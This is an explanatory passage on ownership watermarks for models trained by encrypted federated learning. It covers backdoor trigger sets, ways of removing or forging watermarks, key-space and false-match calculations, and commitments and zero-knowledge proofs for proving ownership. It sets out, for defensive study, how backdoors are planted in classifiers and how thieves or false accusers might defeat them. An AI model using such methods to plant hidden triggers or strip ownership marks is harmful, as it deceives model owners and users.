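Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and trained two standard image networks, LeNet and VGG, on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided the data among the clients in three ways. This matters because clients in a real project rarely have the same mix of classes, and averaging works less well when their updates conflict.

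The watermarked models gave the planned label on more than 98% of the trigger set. Models without the watermark matched at most 11% of the labels, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Trent could therefore set the pass mark almost anywhere between these two rates and rarely be wrong about a model that nobody had tampered with. The watermark reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases.

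A thief is likely to tamper, though, so Yang and colleagues also tested three ways of removing a watermark:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on ordinary data, in the hope that the network forgets the trigger set.
- **Pruning** sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones.
- **Quantisation** stores the weights with fewer digits.

The paper describes the scheme as robust against removal, but the watermark did not survive every test. A failure is serious if the model remains accurate, because the thief then has a useful copy that Alice can't identify. It matters less if removing the watermark also makes the model worthless, as deleting nearly all the weights would.

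These results date from 2022 and cover small images in ten classes, so they provide little evidence about language models or about thieves who use more recent removal methods.

### A theorem that depends on an experiment

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem about robustness, but its proof relies on an empirical claim from earlier work, so the proof holds only if that claim is true.

Keeping the trigger secret from Carol also depends on the unproven assumption that a lattice problem is hard. But that problem is the same for every model, and cryptographers have spent years trying to solve it. An empirical claim about removing watermarks could hold for one network and fail for another, or fail once someone invents a better attack. A designer can make the encryption more secure by choosing a longer key, but no comparable setting makes a watermark harder to remove by a known amount.

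The scheme gives Alice good reason to believe that Carol's server can't read her trigger. Her evidence that Eva can't remove it is much weaker, since it consists only of certain attacks failing in certain experiments.

### What the other clients can see

Eva reads the combined model after every round, and the scaling makes Alice's contribution easier for her to notice. In the example with 100 clients, the second weight changes by −0.12 in the first round, the same amount as on Alice's machine. Without scaling, it would have changed by −0.0012. In a real network, every weight changes for many reasons, so Eva would find it harder to identify the trigger. But she can save the model from each round and compare the versions, while a buyer sees only the finished model.

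Yang and colleagues assume that every party except the initiator is semi-honest. Without this assumption, Eva could generate her own keys, train on her own trigger set and scale up her update. The model would then reproduce both her trigger set and Alice's, and Trent would find two valid watermarks. Non-ambiguity doesn't prevent this, because Eva has embedded a real watermark, as Alice did, rather than forging one.

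Carol's server could also drop Alice's update. Alice would eventually notice that the model wasn't learning her trigger set, but she couldn't easily tell whether the server had dropped her update or the other clients' data had overwhelmed it.

A backdoor watermark also creates a risk for honest users, because it makes the model give wrong answers by design and could become a weakness if the trigger leaks. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that such watermarks produce unintuitive predictions, and aims for a client-side backdoor that does no harm.

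### Confirming that the server used an update

Two proposals from 2026 address the possibility that the server leaves out some clients' updates. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* uses the same mechanism as Alice's watermark to check whether the server included a client's update. A backdoor from that update should appear in the combined model only if the server included it. The backdoor serves as evidence for a single round, so it is meant to fade quickly, whereas Alice needs hers to last.

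*Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) puts the mark in the ciphertext instead of the model. The client marks its encrypted update before uploading it. The server adds the ciphertexts as usual, without having to know about the mark, and the model's owner checks for it when decrypting the total. One version survives additions, which is enough for a plain average. A second version also survives multiplications, so it works for weighted averages.

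This could tell Alice whether the total included her update, but it wouldn't help her identify Eva's copy, because the mark was in the ciphertexts and Eva would sell the decrypted weights.

### Several owners

In a hospital consortium, each member may want to prove that it helped build the model. *FedIPR* (2021) let every client embed and verify a private watermark, but the watermarks can interfere with one another when there are many clients. *FLClear* (2025) gives each client a vector as its key, chosen to have little in common with the other clients' keys. To verify a claim, the arbiter reconstructs an image from the model and can compare it by eye with the client's original, without relying on an arbitrary statistical threshold.

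Another approach, *RobWE* (2024), relies on the server to detect tampering. The server divides a common watermark into slices and sends one to each client, which embeds the slice along with a private watermark. Before each round of averaging, the server looks for clients that have tampered with their watermarks and rejects their updates. Carol's server can't read the updates, so it couldn't run this check.

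In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026), the clients share a single watermark. No client knows the key, and only a group of at least t clients can check for the watermark. With five hospitals and t = 3, any three can prove where a model came from, but one or two can't. The watermark is a direction τ in the space of weights instead of a set of inputs, so the clients need white-box access to the model to check for it.

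The key is shared with a method invented by Shamir. To share the number 10 among three clients so that any two can recover it, choose a straight line that has the value 10 at zero, such as 10 + 4x. The clients receive its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 14, 18 and 22. Two points determine a line, so the first two clients can calculate 2 × 14 − 18 = 10. A single point fits a line through any value at zero, so one client learns nothing. (The real scheme uses modular arithmetic and shares every coordinate of τ this way.)

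To embed the watermark, the clients need shares that add up to τ. They get these by multiplying their values by fixed public numbers, which are 3, −3 and 1 here:

3 × 14 − 3 × 18 + 1 × 22 = 42 − 54 + 22 = 10.

Each client scales its part to the recent size of the updates and adds it to its trained model. Averaging the models combines the parts into a small step in the direction τ. Unlike separate watermarks, this one doesn't weaken as the number of clients grows, because all clients push the same way.

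The clients can also check a suspected model without reconstructing the key. If one of the model's weights is 2, the first two clients compute 2 × 14 = 28 and 2 × 18 = 36. They combine these as 2 × 28 − 36 = 20, which is the weight times the secret 10. The sum of these products over all weights measures how closely the model aligns with τ.

Bakr and colleagues accept a watermark if this alignment is at least four standard deviations above the average for unmarked models. An unmarked model would pass this test by chance about three times in 100,000. For their CIFAR-10 networks, the threshold is a cosine of only about 0.04, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none.

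The shared watermark stayed above the threshold with up to 128 clients. A comparison scheme with a separate watermark for each client fell below it with 16 or more clients, despite using a strength setting four times as high. With 32 clients, the shared watermark lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.08% to 87.93%. Stronger settings reduced accuracy further, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. At the highest strength, its table shows a loss of 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while the text gives 4.6.

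Bakr and colleagues also report how well their watermark resists removal by a thief. It survived the removal of 90% of the weights and rounding to four bits. Fine-tuning with up to a fifth of the training data didn't erase it without a large loss of accuracy, even when the attacker used saved models from earlier rounds to estimate τ. Distillation, in which the thief trains a new network on the stolen model's outputs, did remove it, but needs considerable data and computation.

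The scheme still assumes that all clients follow the protocol during training. Because every round pushes the model in the same direction, the sequence of models contains information about τ. Bakr and colleagues have no proof that estimating τ is hard, so a better attack may exist.

Bakr and colleagues' server also sees more than Carol's. They use secure aggregation, a protocol that hides the individual updates from the server but reveals their sum, so the server can read the combined model. Embedding the watermark requires only sums, which an additive homomorphic scheme can also compute, so the same method should work on ciphertexts, although they didn't test this.

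### Servers that mark encrypted models

Two papers in 2024 answered the survey's open problem of how a server can mark a model it can't read. *A White-Box Watermarking Modulation for Encrypted DNN in Homomorphic Federated Learning* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary watermarking fails under homomorphic encryption mainly because it uses functions that aren't polynomials. Lansari and colleagues designed a white-box method that works within the encryption's limits, first for a single encrypted model and then for a server in federated learning. The method performed about as well on encrypted models as on unencrypted ones.

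*FedCrypt* (2024) looks for the watermark in the network's activations, the intermediate values the network computes for a given input. The server has a trigger set and trains a projection, a function that turns the activations for the inputs in that set into the watermark.

A small example shows how a projection can carry a message. Suppose the watermark consists of the bits 1 and 0, and two trigger images produce the activations (1, −1) and (2, 1) in some layer. Multiplying these by the projection (1, −3) and adding gives

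1 × 1 + (−3) × (−1) = 4 and 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1.

The projection recovers the watermark if a positive number stands for 1 and a negative number for 0. But with only two images, someone could find a projection that extracts almost any two bits from an unmarked model. A convincing watermark therefore needs many more bits than the projection can fit by chance, and the verifier should check that the same projection doesn't extract the watermark from other models.

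*FedCrypt* reports accuracy and robustness similar to those of unencrypted models. It also lets the server and the clients jointly prove their ownership without disclosing private information. Girija and Panjanathan (2026), in *FedHoeffCrypt*, apply the same general idea, a server-side watermark on an encrypted model, to intrusion detection in networks of connected devices. They report higher accuracy and less computation than existing systems on three network traffic datasets.

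A server's view can also be restricted without encryption. *Sigil* (2025) concerns split learning, where the clients run part of the network and the server runs the rest. The clients send the server intermediate activations but keep their inputs and labels. The server can still embed a watermark through the gradients it sends back.

All these server-side schemes hide the clients' data or the model from the server, but the server chooses the watermark and therefore knows it, which is a drawback for Alice. They suit a project in which Carol is an owner and wants to protect the model from dishonest clients. The watermarks of *FedCrypt* and of Lansari and colleagues also require access to the inside of a suspected copy, which a thief who sells only the model's answers won't provide. Alice's scheme avoids both problems, but she has to take part in the training and trust the other clients not to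 interfere.

| Scheme | Who adds the watermark | What the server can read | What verification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One client | Ciphertexts only | Answers to the trigger set |
| *RobWE* | Every client, using slices from the server | The updates | The weights |
| Bakr and colleagues | All clients together | The combined model, but no single update | The weights and at least t clients |
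| *FedCrypt* | The server | Its own trigger set, but not the model | The activations for the trigger set |
| *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* | Each client, in its ciphertext | Ciphertexts only | The encrypted total and the decryption key |

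## How large the key space must be

The usual 128-bit encryption keeps Carol's server from reading Alice's data, but Eva doesn't have to break it. She has a readable copy of the finished model and can test guesses at the trigger by querying that copy. Security against this attack therefore depends on how many triggers Alice could have chosen, which the encryption doesn't affect.

The single bright pixel in the digit classifier is an extreme case because it has only 784 possible positions, which is less than 10 bits. Encrypting the training images with a longer key doesn't increase that number. Carol can't test guesses while she has only ciphertexts, but once Alice sells access to the model, Carol can test them by querying it like any other customer.

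A separate number measures the risk to innocent developers, whose models might match Alice's labels by luck.

| Number | What it limits | Example | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the encryption key | Carol reading the training data | 2¹²⁸ operations for the best known attack | 128 |
| Number of trigger keys | Eva guessing the trigger on the finished model | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ keys in the scheme of Yang and colleagues | 56.6 |
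| Chance of passing the test by luck | Claims against models that nobody copied | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ for 50 of 100 labels with ten classes | 77 |

### Counting Alice's keys

In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, the location key sets the order of the noise patches and the classification key sets the labels. The full scheme takes as many steps as the model has classes and uses each label exactly once. (The small example with the labels 7, 0, 7, 4 was looser than this.)

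Suppose Alice divides each image into 4 × 4 = 16 patches and the model has ten classes. She has 16 choices for the first patch, 15 for the second, and so on down to 7 for the tenth:

16 × 15 × … × 7 = 29,059,430,400 location keys.

She can put the ten labels in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. With μ × ν patches and k classes, the general count is

(μν)! × k! / (μν − k)!

and here it comes to about 1.05 × 10¹⁷, or 2 to the power 56.6.

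The noise in the patches does not enlarge the key space. Yang and colleagues trained the watermark on 100 images, and it still worked on 1,000 images built from the same key. The models had learned where the patches were, so Eva can fill the patches with her own noise.

The number of possible keys depends heavily on the number of classes. With 16 patches and two classes, as in a classifier that approves or refuses loans, there are 16 × 15 × 2 = 480. Image size also limits the number, because a patch can't be smaller than a pixel. The experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images, which allow at most 1,024 patches, and with ten classes that would give only about 122 bits. Cryptographers can lengthen an encryption key indefinitely for more security, but Alice would need larger images or more classes.

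### The estimate of 3,170 years

To illustrate the security of the 16-patch scheme, Yang and colleagues estimate how long an attacker would need to try every key. They assume that the model takes 0.01 seconds per image and that the attacker tests each key on 1,000 images, or ten seconds per key. At that rate, they calculate that the search would take about 3,170 years.

That doesn't agree with their own count:

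- 1.05 × 10¹⁷ keys × 10 seconds = 1.05 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 33 billion years.
- 3,170 years is about 10¹¹ seconds, enough for only 10¹⁰ keys.

The smaller number probably comes from a different part of the argument. Instead of searching for Alice's key, a forger could invent one and hope that the model's answers fit it. Yang and colleagues give the number of ways to label ten steps with ten classes as kᵏ, or 10¹⁰. The paper presents 3,170 years as the time to search all secret keys, but the figure seems to apply to a forger who guesses labels.

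Neither figure is a good guide to a real attack. A wrong key usually fails on the first image or two, so Eva has no reason to test the other 998, and she can run a copy of the model on each computer she has.

### Keys that people choose

The number of keys measures how hard a key is to guess only if every key is equally likely. Yang and colleagues' procedure draws the key at random, but they add that the owner can also choose it carefully. An owner who chooses an order for 16 squares might well start at the top left and go along the rows, which would make the key easier to guess.

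Suppose Alice uses that obvious order, with the labels from 0 to 9, half the time, and draws a random key otherwise. Eva then finds the key on her first guess half the time. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, averages log₂(1/p) over all keys, where p is the probability of each. Here it is about 29 bits, the same as for a key drawn uniformly from hundreds of millions. Cryptographers therefore prefer min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p) for the most likely key alone, and here it is 1 bit.

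### Keys that fall apart into pieces

A large key space is necessary, because an attacker could otherwise try every key, but it isn't sufficient, even when the key is chosen uniformly at random. The classic example is the substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout a message. It has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶ or 88 bits, several billion times as many as the 16-patch scheme. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take around 13 billion years. People still solve such ciphers with pencil and paper, because they can guess the key a letter at a time. The most common symbol in a long English message is probably E, and a correct guess makes parts of other words recognisable.

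Alice's patches might have the same weakness, because she adds them one at a time. The first trigger image has a single patch filled. If Eva could recognise when she had the right one, perhaps because the model gave the same confident answer whatever the noise, she would need at most 16 guesses for it. She could keep that patch and try the other 15 positions for the second. The whole location key would then take at most

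16 + 15 + 14 + … + 7 = 115 guesses,

and the model's answers would supply the labels. At 100 noise samples per guess, this is about two minutes of computing.

This calculation is conditional, not a finding about the scheme. A network might answer just as confidently when the wrong patch is filled, and then Eva would learn nothing from a partial key. Testing whether this happens would require training watermarked models.

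A second calculation doesn't involve partial keys. Apart from the noise, a trigger image depends only on which positions are filled, so many keys lead to the same image. Sixteen positions allow 58,650 selections of between one and ten patches. Eva could query her copy of the model on one image of each kind in about ten minutes, or on ten of each in under two hours. She would then have the model's output for every kind of image the 10¹⁷ keys can produce, and could finish the search by looking up outputs in a table.

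Eva may not be able to pick out Alice's key, because other location keys may also produce ten different labels in ten steps. If the model's answers to unfamiliar patch images were random but stable, about one location key in 2,756 would have this property, or some ten million in total. Eva could claim any of these working keys as her own if Trent accepted keys without proof that they existed before the model. So the scheme needs a time-stamped commitment much more than the estimate of 3,170 years suggests.

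Verification also shrinks the key space. When Trent tests a suspected copy over the internet, the thief's server receives the trigger images. One image with all ten patches filled shows which ten positions Alice used, and its label reveals one entry in the classification key. That leaves 10! × 9! possible keys, or about 40 bits. If Trent sends images from every step, the thief can sort them by the number of filled patches and recover the entire location key. The 100 abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues used as a trigger set don't have this problem. They chose the pictures and labels at random, so a thief who sees some of them learns nothing about the rest.

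### What smaller patches cost

Cutting the images into more patches gives more possible keys, but Yang and colleagues warn that smaller patches are harder for the model to learn. They compared three patch sizes and found the clearest differences under an attack called PST, which alters the queries rather than the model. The thief's server resizes each incoming image, applies a smoothing filter to some rows and columns, and then distorts the image slightly at random.

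The last four columns show the share of trigger images that still received the planned label after this treatment, for each network on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Patches | Pixels per patch | Key space | LeNet, digits | VGG, digits | LeNet, photographs | VGG, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 | 56.6 bits | 84.8% | 98.9% | 62.1% | 77.9% |
| 6 × 6 | 5 × 5 | 71.5 bits | 94.7% | 80.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
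| 16 × 16 | 2 × 2 | 101.5 bits | 67.6% | 54.4% | 41.3% | 52.9% |

A smoothing filter easily erases a patch of four pixels. The smallest patches also did worst when a thief continued training the model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the network memorising details so tiny that small changes to its weights disturbed them. Rounding the weights to three bits left 94.9% of the watermark in LeNet's photograph model with 16 patches and 46.8% with 256, although the 256-patch model also lost much of its ordinary accuracy.

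It is harder to tell how well the three sizes work before any attack, because the paper's figures for this are identical to an earlier set of results about different ways of dividing the data among clients. One of the two sets is presumably a copying error. The pruning results give a better idea. With 5% of the weights removed, which hardly affects a network, the LeNet digit model gave the planned label on every trigger image when there were 16 or 36 patches, but on 92.3% of them when there were 256.

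Yang and colleagues recommend both of the larger patch sizes and use 4 × 4 as their default. 6 × 6 looks like the better choice on these results, because it is about as robust and has about 32,000 times as many keys. It would also lengthen the table attack from ten minutes to about 45 days on one processor. However, if Eva could recognise partial keys, she would need only 315 guesses (36 + 35 + … + 27).

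### A checksum that gives no partial answers

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor whose key does not have this weakness, at least against someone who can only query the model. They present it as a simpler construction before their signature-based backdoor.

The trainer divides the numbers in an input into n groups and draws a secret string v of n random bits. For each group, the model computes a bit that is 1 if an odd number of the group's values are zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. The backdoor activates only if all n bits match v. The sign of one other chosen input number then determines the model's answer, in place of its usual calculation.

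Take six numbers in three groups:

(0.4, −0.2), (0.1, 0.3), (−0.5, −0.7).

The groups contain one, two and zero non-negative numbers, so the results are 1, 0, 0. If v is 1, 1, 0, the second result doesn't match. Changing 0.3 to −0.3 corrects it and activates the backdoor. The trigger holder needs to change at most one sign per group, plus one to choose the answer.

For any fixed input, each group has a ½ chance of matching its random key bit, so the chance that all n groups match and open the backdoor by accident is 2⁻ⁿ. Each added bit halves this chance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of around 2,048, which gives a chance of about 3 in 10⁶¹⁷. However, a longer key may require more changes to the input, and the input must contain many more numbers than the key has bits.

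An attacker who gets 2,047 groups right sees the same answer from the model as one who gets them all wrong, so the attacker can't tell from the answers whether a guess is close. With Alice's patches, an attacker might be able to recognize a nearly correct key.

This protection disappears if the attacker sees more than the network's answers. The bits of v are part of the network, where an engineer can find them. Anyone who knows the groups can also get the key from a single triggered input, because its n results are the key. This works even with a key space of 2²⁰⁴⁸, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues go on to replace the checksum with a digital signature.

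### Matching the labels by luck

Besides the risk that Eva guesses a key, Trent has to worry about false positives, where a model that wasn't copied from Alice's happens to agree with her trigger set.

If each trigger image has a chance p of matching and the images are independent, the chance of at least m matches among n images is the tail of the binomial distribution:

P(at least m) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n.

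Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j images match. With three images and ten classes, the chance of at least two matches is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028. With 100 images, the chance of at least 50 matches is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. A pass mark of 65 would reduce the chance to below 2⁻¹²⁸, but Trent hardly needs that, because a false accuser must commit to a trigger set before the model exists and gets one chance per commitment, whereas Eva can test billions of trigger keys on her own computer.

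The formula is useful only if the value of p can be justified. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) justifies one for a related problem, in which the owner of a dataset wants to find out who trained on it. The owner pairs images of random pixels with labels drawn uniformly at random. A model that never saw the marked data may assign any class to these images, even the same class to all of them. Because its prediction is independent of the randomly drawn label, the two match with a probability of exactly one over the number of classes. If the model's ten most likely classes out of 1,000 are revealed, the chance of a match is 1% for each image, and at least three matches among ten images would happen by luck about once in 9,000 cases.

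In their experiments, they departed slightly from this argument by drawing 20 image-and-label pairs and keeping the ten that worked best on their own model. The selected labels may no longer be quite random, since a pair could do well partly because ordinary models tend to predict its label anyway.

Alice's scheme departs much further from independence. All images from one step share a label and have the same patches filled, so an unmarked model may well give them all the same answer. A test with 1,000 images then amounts to ten trials, one per step. If the ten answers were independent and random, such a model would match at least half the steps about once in 600 cases. Requiring a match on all ten steps would lower the chance to 10⁻¹⁰, but adding more noise samples could not lower it further.

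Yang and colleagues' unmarked models had a match rate of at most 11%, but this low rate isn't conclusive. Each label belongs to exactly one of the ten steps, so a model that gives every image the same label would score 10%. Trent should therefore count steps instead of images.

A limited number of trials on unmarked models can't show that the rate of false matches is very small. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), on fingerprints in the text of language models, found no false positives in 100 trials. It used a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the observations, which is 3% here at 95% confidence. Very small error probabilities have to be calculated by combining many queries, which assumes that the queries are independent. Many tests are far more lenient. According to *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), tests of whether a model learned from a backdoored dataset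 typically use a significance level of 0.05, which allows a wrong accusation in one innocent case out of 20.

### How many trigger images Alice needs

Adi and colleagues turn the binomial argument into a minimum size for the trigger set. Write |T| for the number of trigger images, |L| for the number of labels and ε for the fraction of errors that the verifier tolerates. They want a cheat who commits to a random set to pass with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the result of many independent trials can stray from its average:

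1. The cheat expects to match a fraction 1/|L| of the labels but needs at least 1 − ε.
2. The gap between the two is t = 1 − ε − 1/|L|.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of exceeding the average by t or more is at most e^(−2t²|T|).
4. This is at most 2⁻ⁿ if 2t²|T| ≥ n × ln 2.

The trigger set is therefore large enough if

|T| ≥ n × ln 2 / (2 × (1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

The paper prints a different formula, |T| > n × ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1). With ten labels and ε = 0.05, the denominator is −0.85, so the minimum size would be negative and even an empty trigger set would satisfy the bound. This looks like an algebra mistake, and it doesn't affect the experiments.

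For n = 128, ten labels and ε = 0.05, the corrected bound gives 62 images. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the exact binomial sum shows that 44 are enough. With two labels the bound rises to 220, because a random guess is right half the time. Adi and colleagues used 100 images for models with 10 and 100 classes. Their unmarked models matched 7% and 1% of the labels respectively, close to the rates expected from random guessing. The watermarked models matched all of them.

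The bound depends on four conditions. The tolerated error ε must be low enough that 1 − ε is greater than 1/|L|. The images must be independent, so near-duplicates can't be counted separately. The cheat must commit before seeing the model. The model must also label meaningless images at random, and this assumption causes the most trouble. An honest owner doesn't need it, because the owner's labels are already random, but the bound is supposed to stop a cheat, who can choose both the images and the labels.

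### Trigger sets built to match

Many small changes to an image fool several independently trained networks in the same way. A cheat can collect such images, record the networks' wrong answers and commit to both as a trigger set. Any later model for the same task is then likely to give the same wrong answers. Adi and colleagues overlook this possibility in their proof because they assume that an accurate model rarely errs on any ordinary images the cheat picks, but accuracy is only an average over all images.

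Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested a false ownership claim. They trained the accuser's model on one half of CIFAR-10 and the innocent model on the other half, using different network designs. The accuser spent about three hours training ten more models as practice targets, then 14 minutes making 100 images that fooled them. The changes to the images were small enough that a person could still easily see what each one showed.

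The innocent model gave the accuser's label on 94.3% of the images. By the binomial formula, 94 matches out of 100 have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶. The false claim's score exceeded every pass mark that Liu and colleagues considered for Adi and colleagues' scheme. Those ranged from 10%, the best score of an unrelated model on an honest trigger set, to 48%, the worst score of a real copy. A similar set scored 68.4% on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, above the strictest pass mark there of 59%.

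A larger key space doesn't help here, because the cheat isn't looking for Alice's key. A time stamp doesn't help either, because the cheat makes the images before the innocent model exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train some independent models and reject any trigger set that those models also match. The judge would have to limit the number of disputes, or a cheat could use them to study the judge's models. Alternatively, the judge could choose the trigger set, but Alice would then have to involve Trent before every release and tell him her trigger. Training the innocent model to resist altered images cut the false matches to 32.5%, which is still above the middle pass mark of 29%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

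Another remedy is to derive both images and labels from a key with a hash function, so that the accuser cannot choose the images or steer the output. The 2026 scheme for hyperdimensional classifiers derives its triggers from a key in a similar way. A cheat could still try many keys on their own model and commit to the one that matches the most labels. With 100 images and ten classes, the best of a trillion keys would match around 36 labels, if the labels behave as independent random draws. Reaching 50 would take roughly 10²³ keys, and the chosen key would then have to match as many labels by chance on the innocent model.

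## Proving that a trigger exists without disclosing it

Suppose Alice accuses Eva of selling a copy of her model. The simplest way to convince Trent is to give him the trigger set and let him query the copy. But if the trigger images leak, any thief can retrain a stolen model to answer them correctly, and Alice can't use them in the next dispute. If she keeps them secret, Trent has to take her word for the result. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes the same dilemma for text watermarks, where an owner who gives a court the secret key risks exposing it.

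A cryptographic commitment fixes the trigger set before any dispute, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed set works on a model without revealing the set.

### Commitments and guessable secrets

A commitment scheme has two algorithms. Com takes a message x and a random string r and returns a commitment c, which Alice publishes. Open takes c, x and r and returns 1 if c is a valid commitment to x under r. The scheme is hiding if c reveals nothing useful about x, and binding if Alice can't find a different message that also opens c.

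Alice can build Com from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a random-looking number of fixed length. The commitment is binding because nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash alone doesn't hide a message that is easy to guess. If Alice publishes the hash of the label 7, Eva can hash all ten digits and look for a match. For the single bright pixel, she needs at most 784 hashes. Even the 10¹⁷ keys of the 16-patch scheme are too few, because a thousand computers each calculating a billion hashes a second would try them all in a little over a day.

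Alice can prevent this by adding a random 128-bit string to the label before hashing it. Eva then has to guess the string too, and there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Alice needs a new string for every item, because if she reused one, opening a single commitment would reveal the string that protects the others. The string protects only the published commitment, so Eva can still test guesses on her copy of the model.

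### A zero-knowledge proof with small numbers

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the three standard requirements. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

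In a small example of Schnorr's identification protocol, Alice claims to know a number x for which 2ˣ = 13 modulo 23. Her secret is x = 7, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so the parties calculate exponents modulo 11.

1. Alice picks a random number, k = 5, and sends 2⁵ = 9 modulo 23.
2. Trent replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say e = 3.
3. Alice sends s = k + e·x = 5 + 21 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.
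4. Trent checks that 2ˢ equals 9 × 13ᵉ modulo 23. Both sides are 16.

If Alice could answer two different challenges after sending the same 9, she could calculate x from the two answers. Someone who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one of the 11 challenges. Trent learns nothing about x from the exchange, because he could have written it himself by choosing e = 3 and s = 4 first and then solving for the opening number, 9. (With numbers this small he could simply try every exponent, but real ones are hundreds of digits long or use other groups where the search is equally hopeless.)

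Trent has to take part in this version. To make a proof that anyone can check later, Alice replaces his random challenge with a hash of the statement and her opening number. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transform.

For a watermark, Alice proves a longer statement, that she knows images, labels and random strings that open the commitments, and that the model gives those labels to those images. She can prove this with a general proof system once she has written the checks as a circuit of simple arithmetic or logical operations.

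### The protocol of Adi and colleagues

The basic protocol that Adi and colleagues proposed in 2018 uses only commitments:

1. Alice generates a trigger set of n images with wrong labels.
2. She commits to each image and each label separately, using 2n random strings.
3. She publishes the 2n commitments as her verification key. The images, labels and strings are her secret marking key.
4. She trains the model on the trigger set along with her ordinary data.
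5. In a dispute, she gives Trent the marking key. He checks that every label is wrong for its image, that the commitments open correctly, and that the suspected model gives all but a fraction ε of the labels.

Trent has to check that the labels are wrong. Otherwise, someone could cheat by committing to ordinary photographs with correct labels, and every accurate model would pass the test.

Alice must publish the verification key before the dispute, with a time stamp that Trent trusts. Liu and colleagues list the forgeries this prevents. A thief might recover Alice's trigger set from the model, add a second watermark to the stolen copy, or search for inputs on which the model happens to give suitable answers. All of these require the finished model, so the thief's time stamp will be later than Alice's. In their version, the commitment also covers the accuser's identity and model, so nobody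 can republish it under another name.

A time stamp doesn't stop the false claims described in the previous section, in which a cheat prepares in advance images that fool many models. *FIT-Print* (2025) tries to make such claims harder by requiring the model's outputs to resemble one specific signature, so fewer outputs count as a match.

### Opening part of the set and proving the rest

If Alice expects several disputes, she can embed several trigger sets and reveal one in each dispute. Because the sets are random, revealing one discloses nothing about the others. But a model can hold only a limited number of sets before its accuracy drops.

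A zero-knowledge proof removes this limit, but it can't easily include the check that the labels are wrong, because that takes a person who looks at the images. Adi and colleagues solve this with a technique called cut-and-choose:

1. Alice commits to 4n pairs of images and labels.
2. She hashes all the commitments together. Each bit of the result decides whether she opens one of the pairs, so she opens about half.
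3. She publishes the opened pairs, and anyone can check that their labels are wrong and that the hash selected them.
4. She trains the model only on the unopened pairs.
5. In a dispute, she proves in zero knowledge that she can open the remaining commitments and that the suspected model gives nearly all of those labels.

A correctly labelled pair stays closed with probability ½, so m of them all stay closed with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With n = 128, Alice commits to 512 pairs and keeps about 256 closed. The chance that more than 128 of these are correctly labelled is below 2⁻¹²⁸ for a single attempt. But a cheater can repeat the process with new commitments, and a trillion attempts would be enough to hide about 40 correctly labelled pairs. An unrelated model would normally still fail on the other closed pairs.

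Cut-and-choose doesn't stop a cheater who uses images that fool many models, because those images' labels really are wrong. Liu and colleagues considered requiring a proof that the owner generated the trigger set by the prescribed procedure. They concluded that this doesn't work for watermarks, since a cheater can choose the images before the proof begins.

The proof also requires access to the suspected model's weights, because the model is part of the circuit. If Eva sells only the model's answers over the internet, Trent has to send the trigger images to her server, where she can record them. A court could order her to hand over the weights, but it might not know whether they came from the model that produces the answers she sells.

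Even with a perfect proof, Eva learns whether a model passed. If Alice agreed to test every model Eva submitted, Eva could alter her copy a little at a time until Alice could no longer produce a proof.

### What the theorem assumes about removal

Adi and colleagues prove that their basic protocol has five properties, provided that the commitments are secure and the backdoor is what they call "strong":

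- **Correctness:** a marked model passes verification.
- **Preserved function:** a marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one.
- **Non-trivial ownership:** nobody can prepare a key in advance that passes on models they haven't seen.
- **Unforgeability:** nobody who knows only the verification key can produce a marking key that fits it.
- **Unremovability:** nobody can efficiently remove the watermark and keep the model accurate.

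The commitments make the proof unforgeable, since a forger would have to open one of them to a second value. The argument for non-trivial ownership has the weakness that Liu and colleagues exploited.

Adi and colleagues prove only part of unremovability. They use a hybrid argument, swapping the commitments for unrelated ones, to show that the published key doesn't help a thief remove the watermark. To rule out other ways of removing it, they assume persistence, which means that any method that quickly produces an accurate model without the trigger would work equally fast from any starting model, even a useless one. Removing the trigger would then be as hard as training a new model.

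Adi and colleagues include persistence in their definition of a strong backdoor, but they don't prove that any real network has it. If someone removes a trigger from a real network with little computation, the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to that network. Their notion of persistence also differs from that of Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns only gradient descent.

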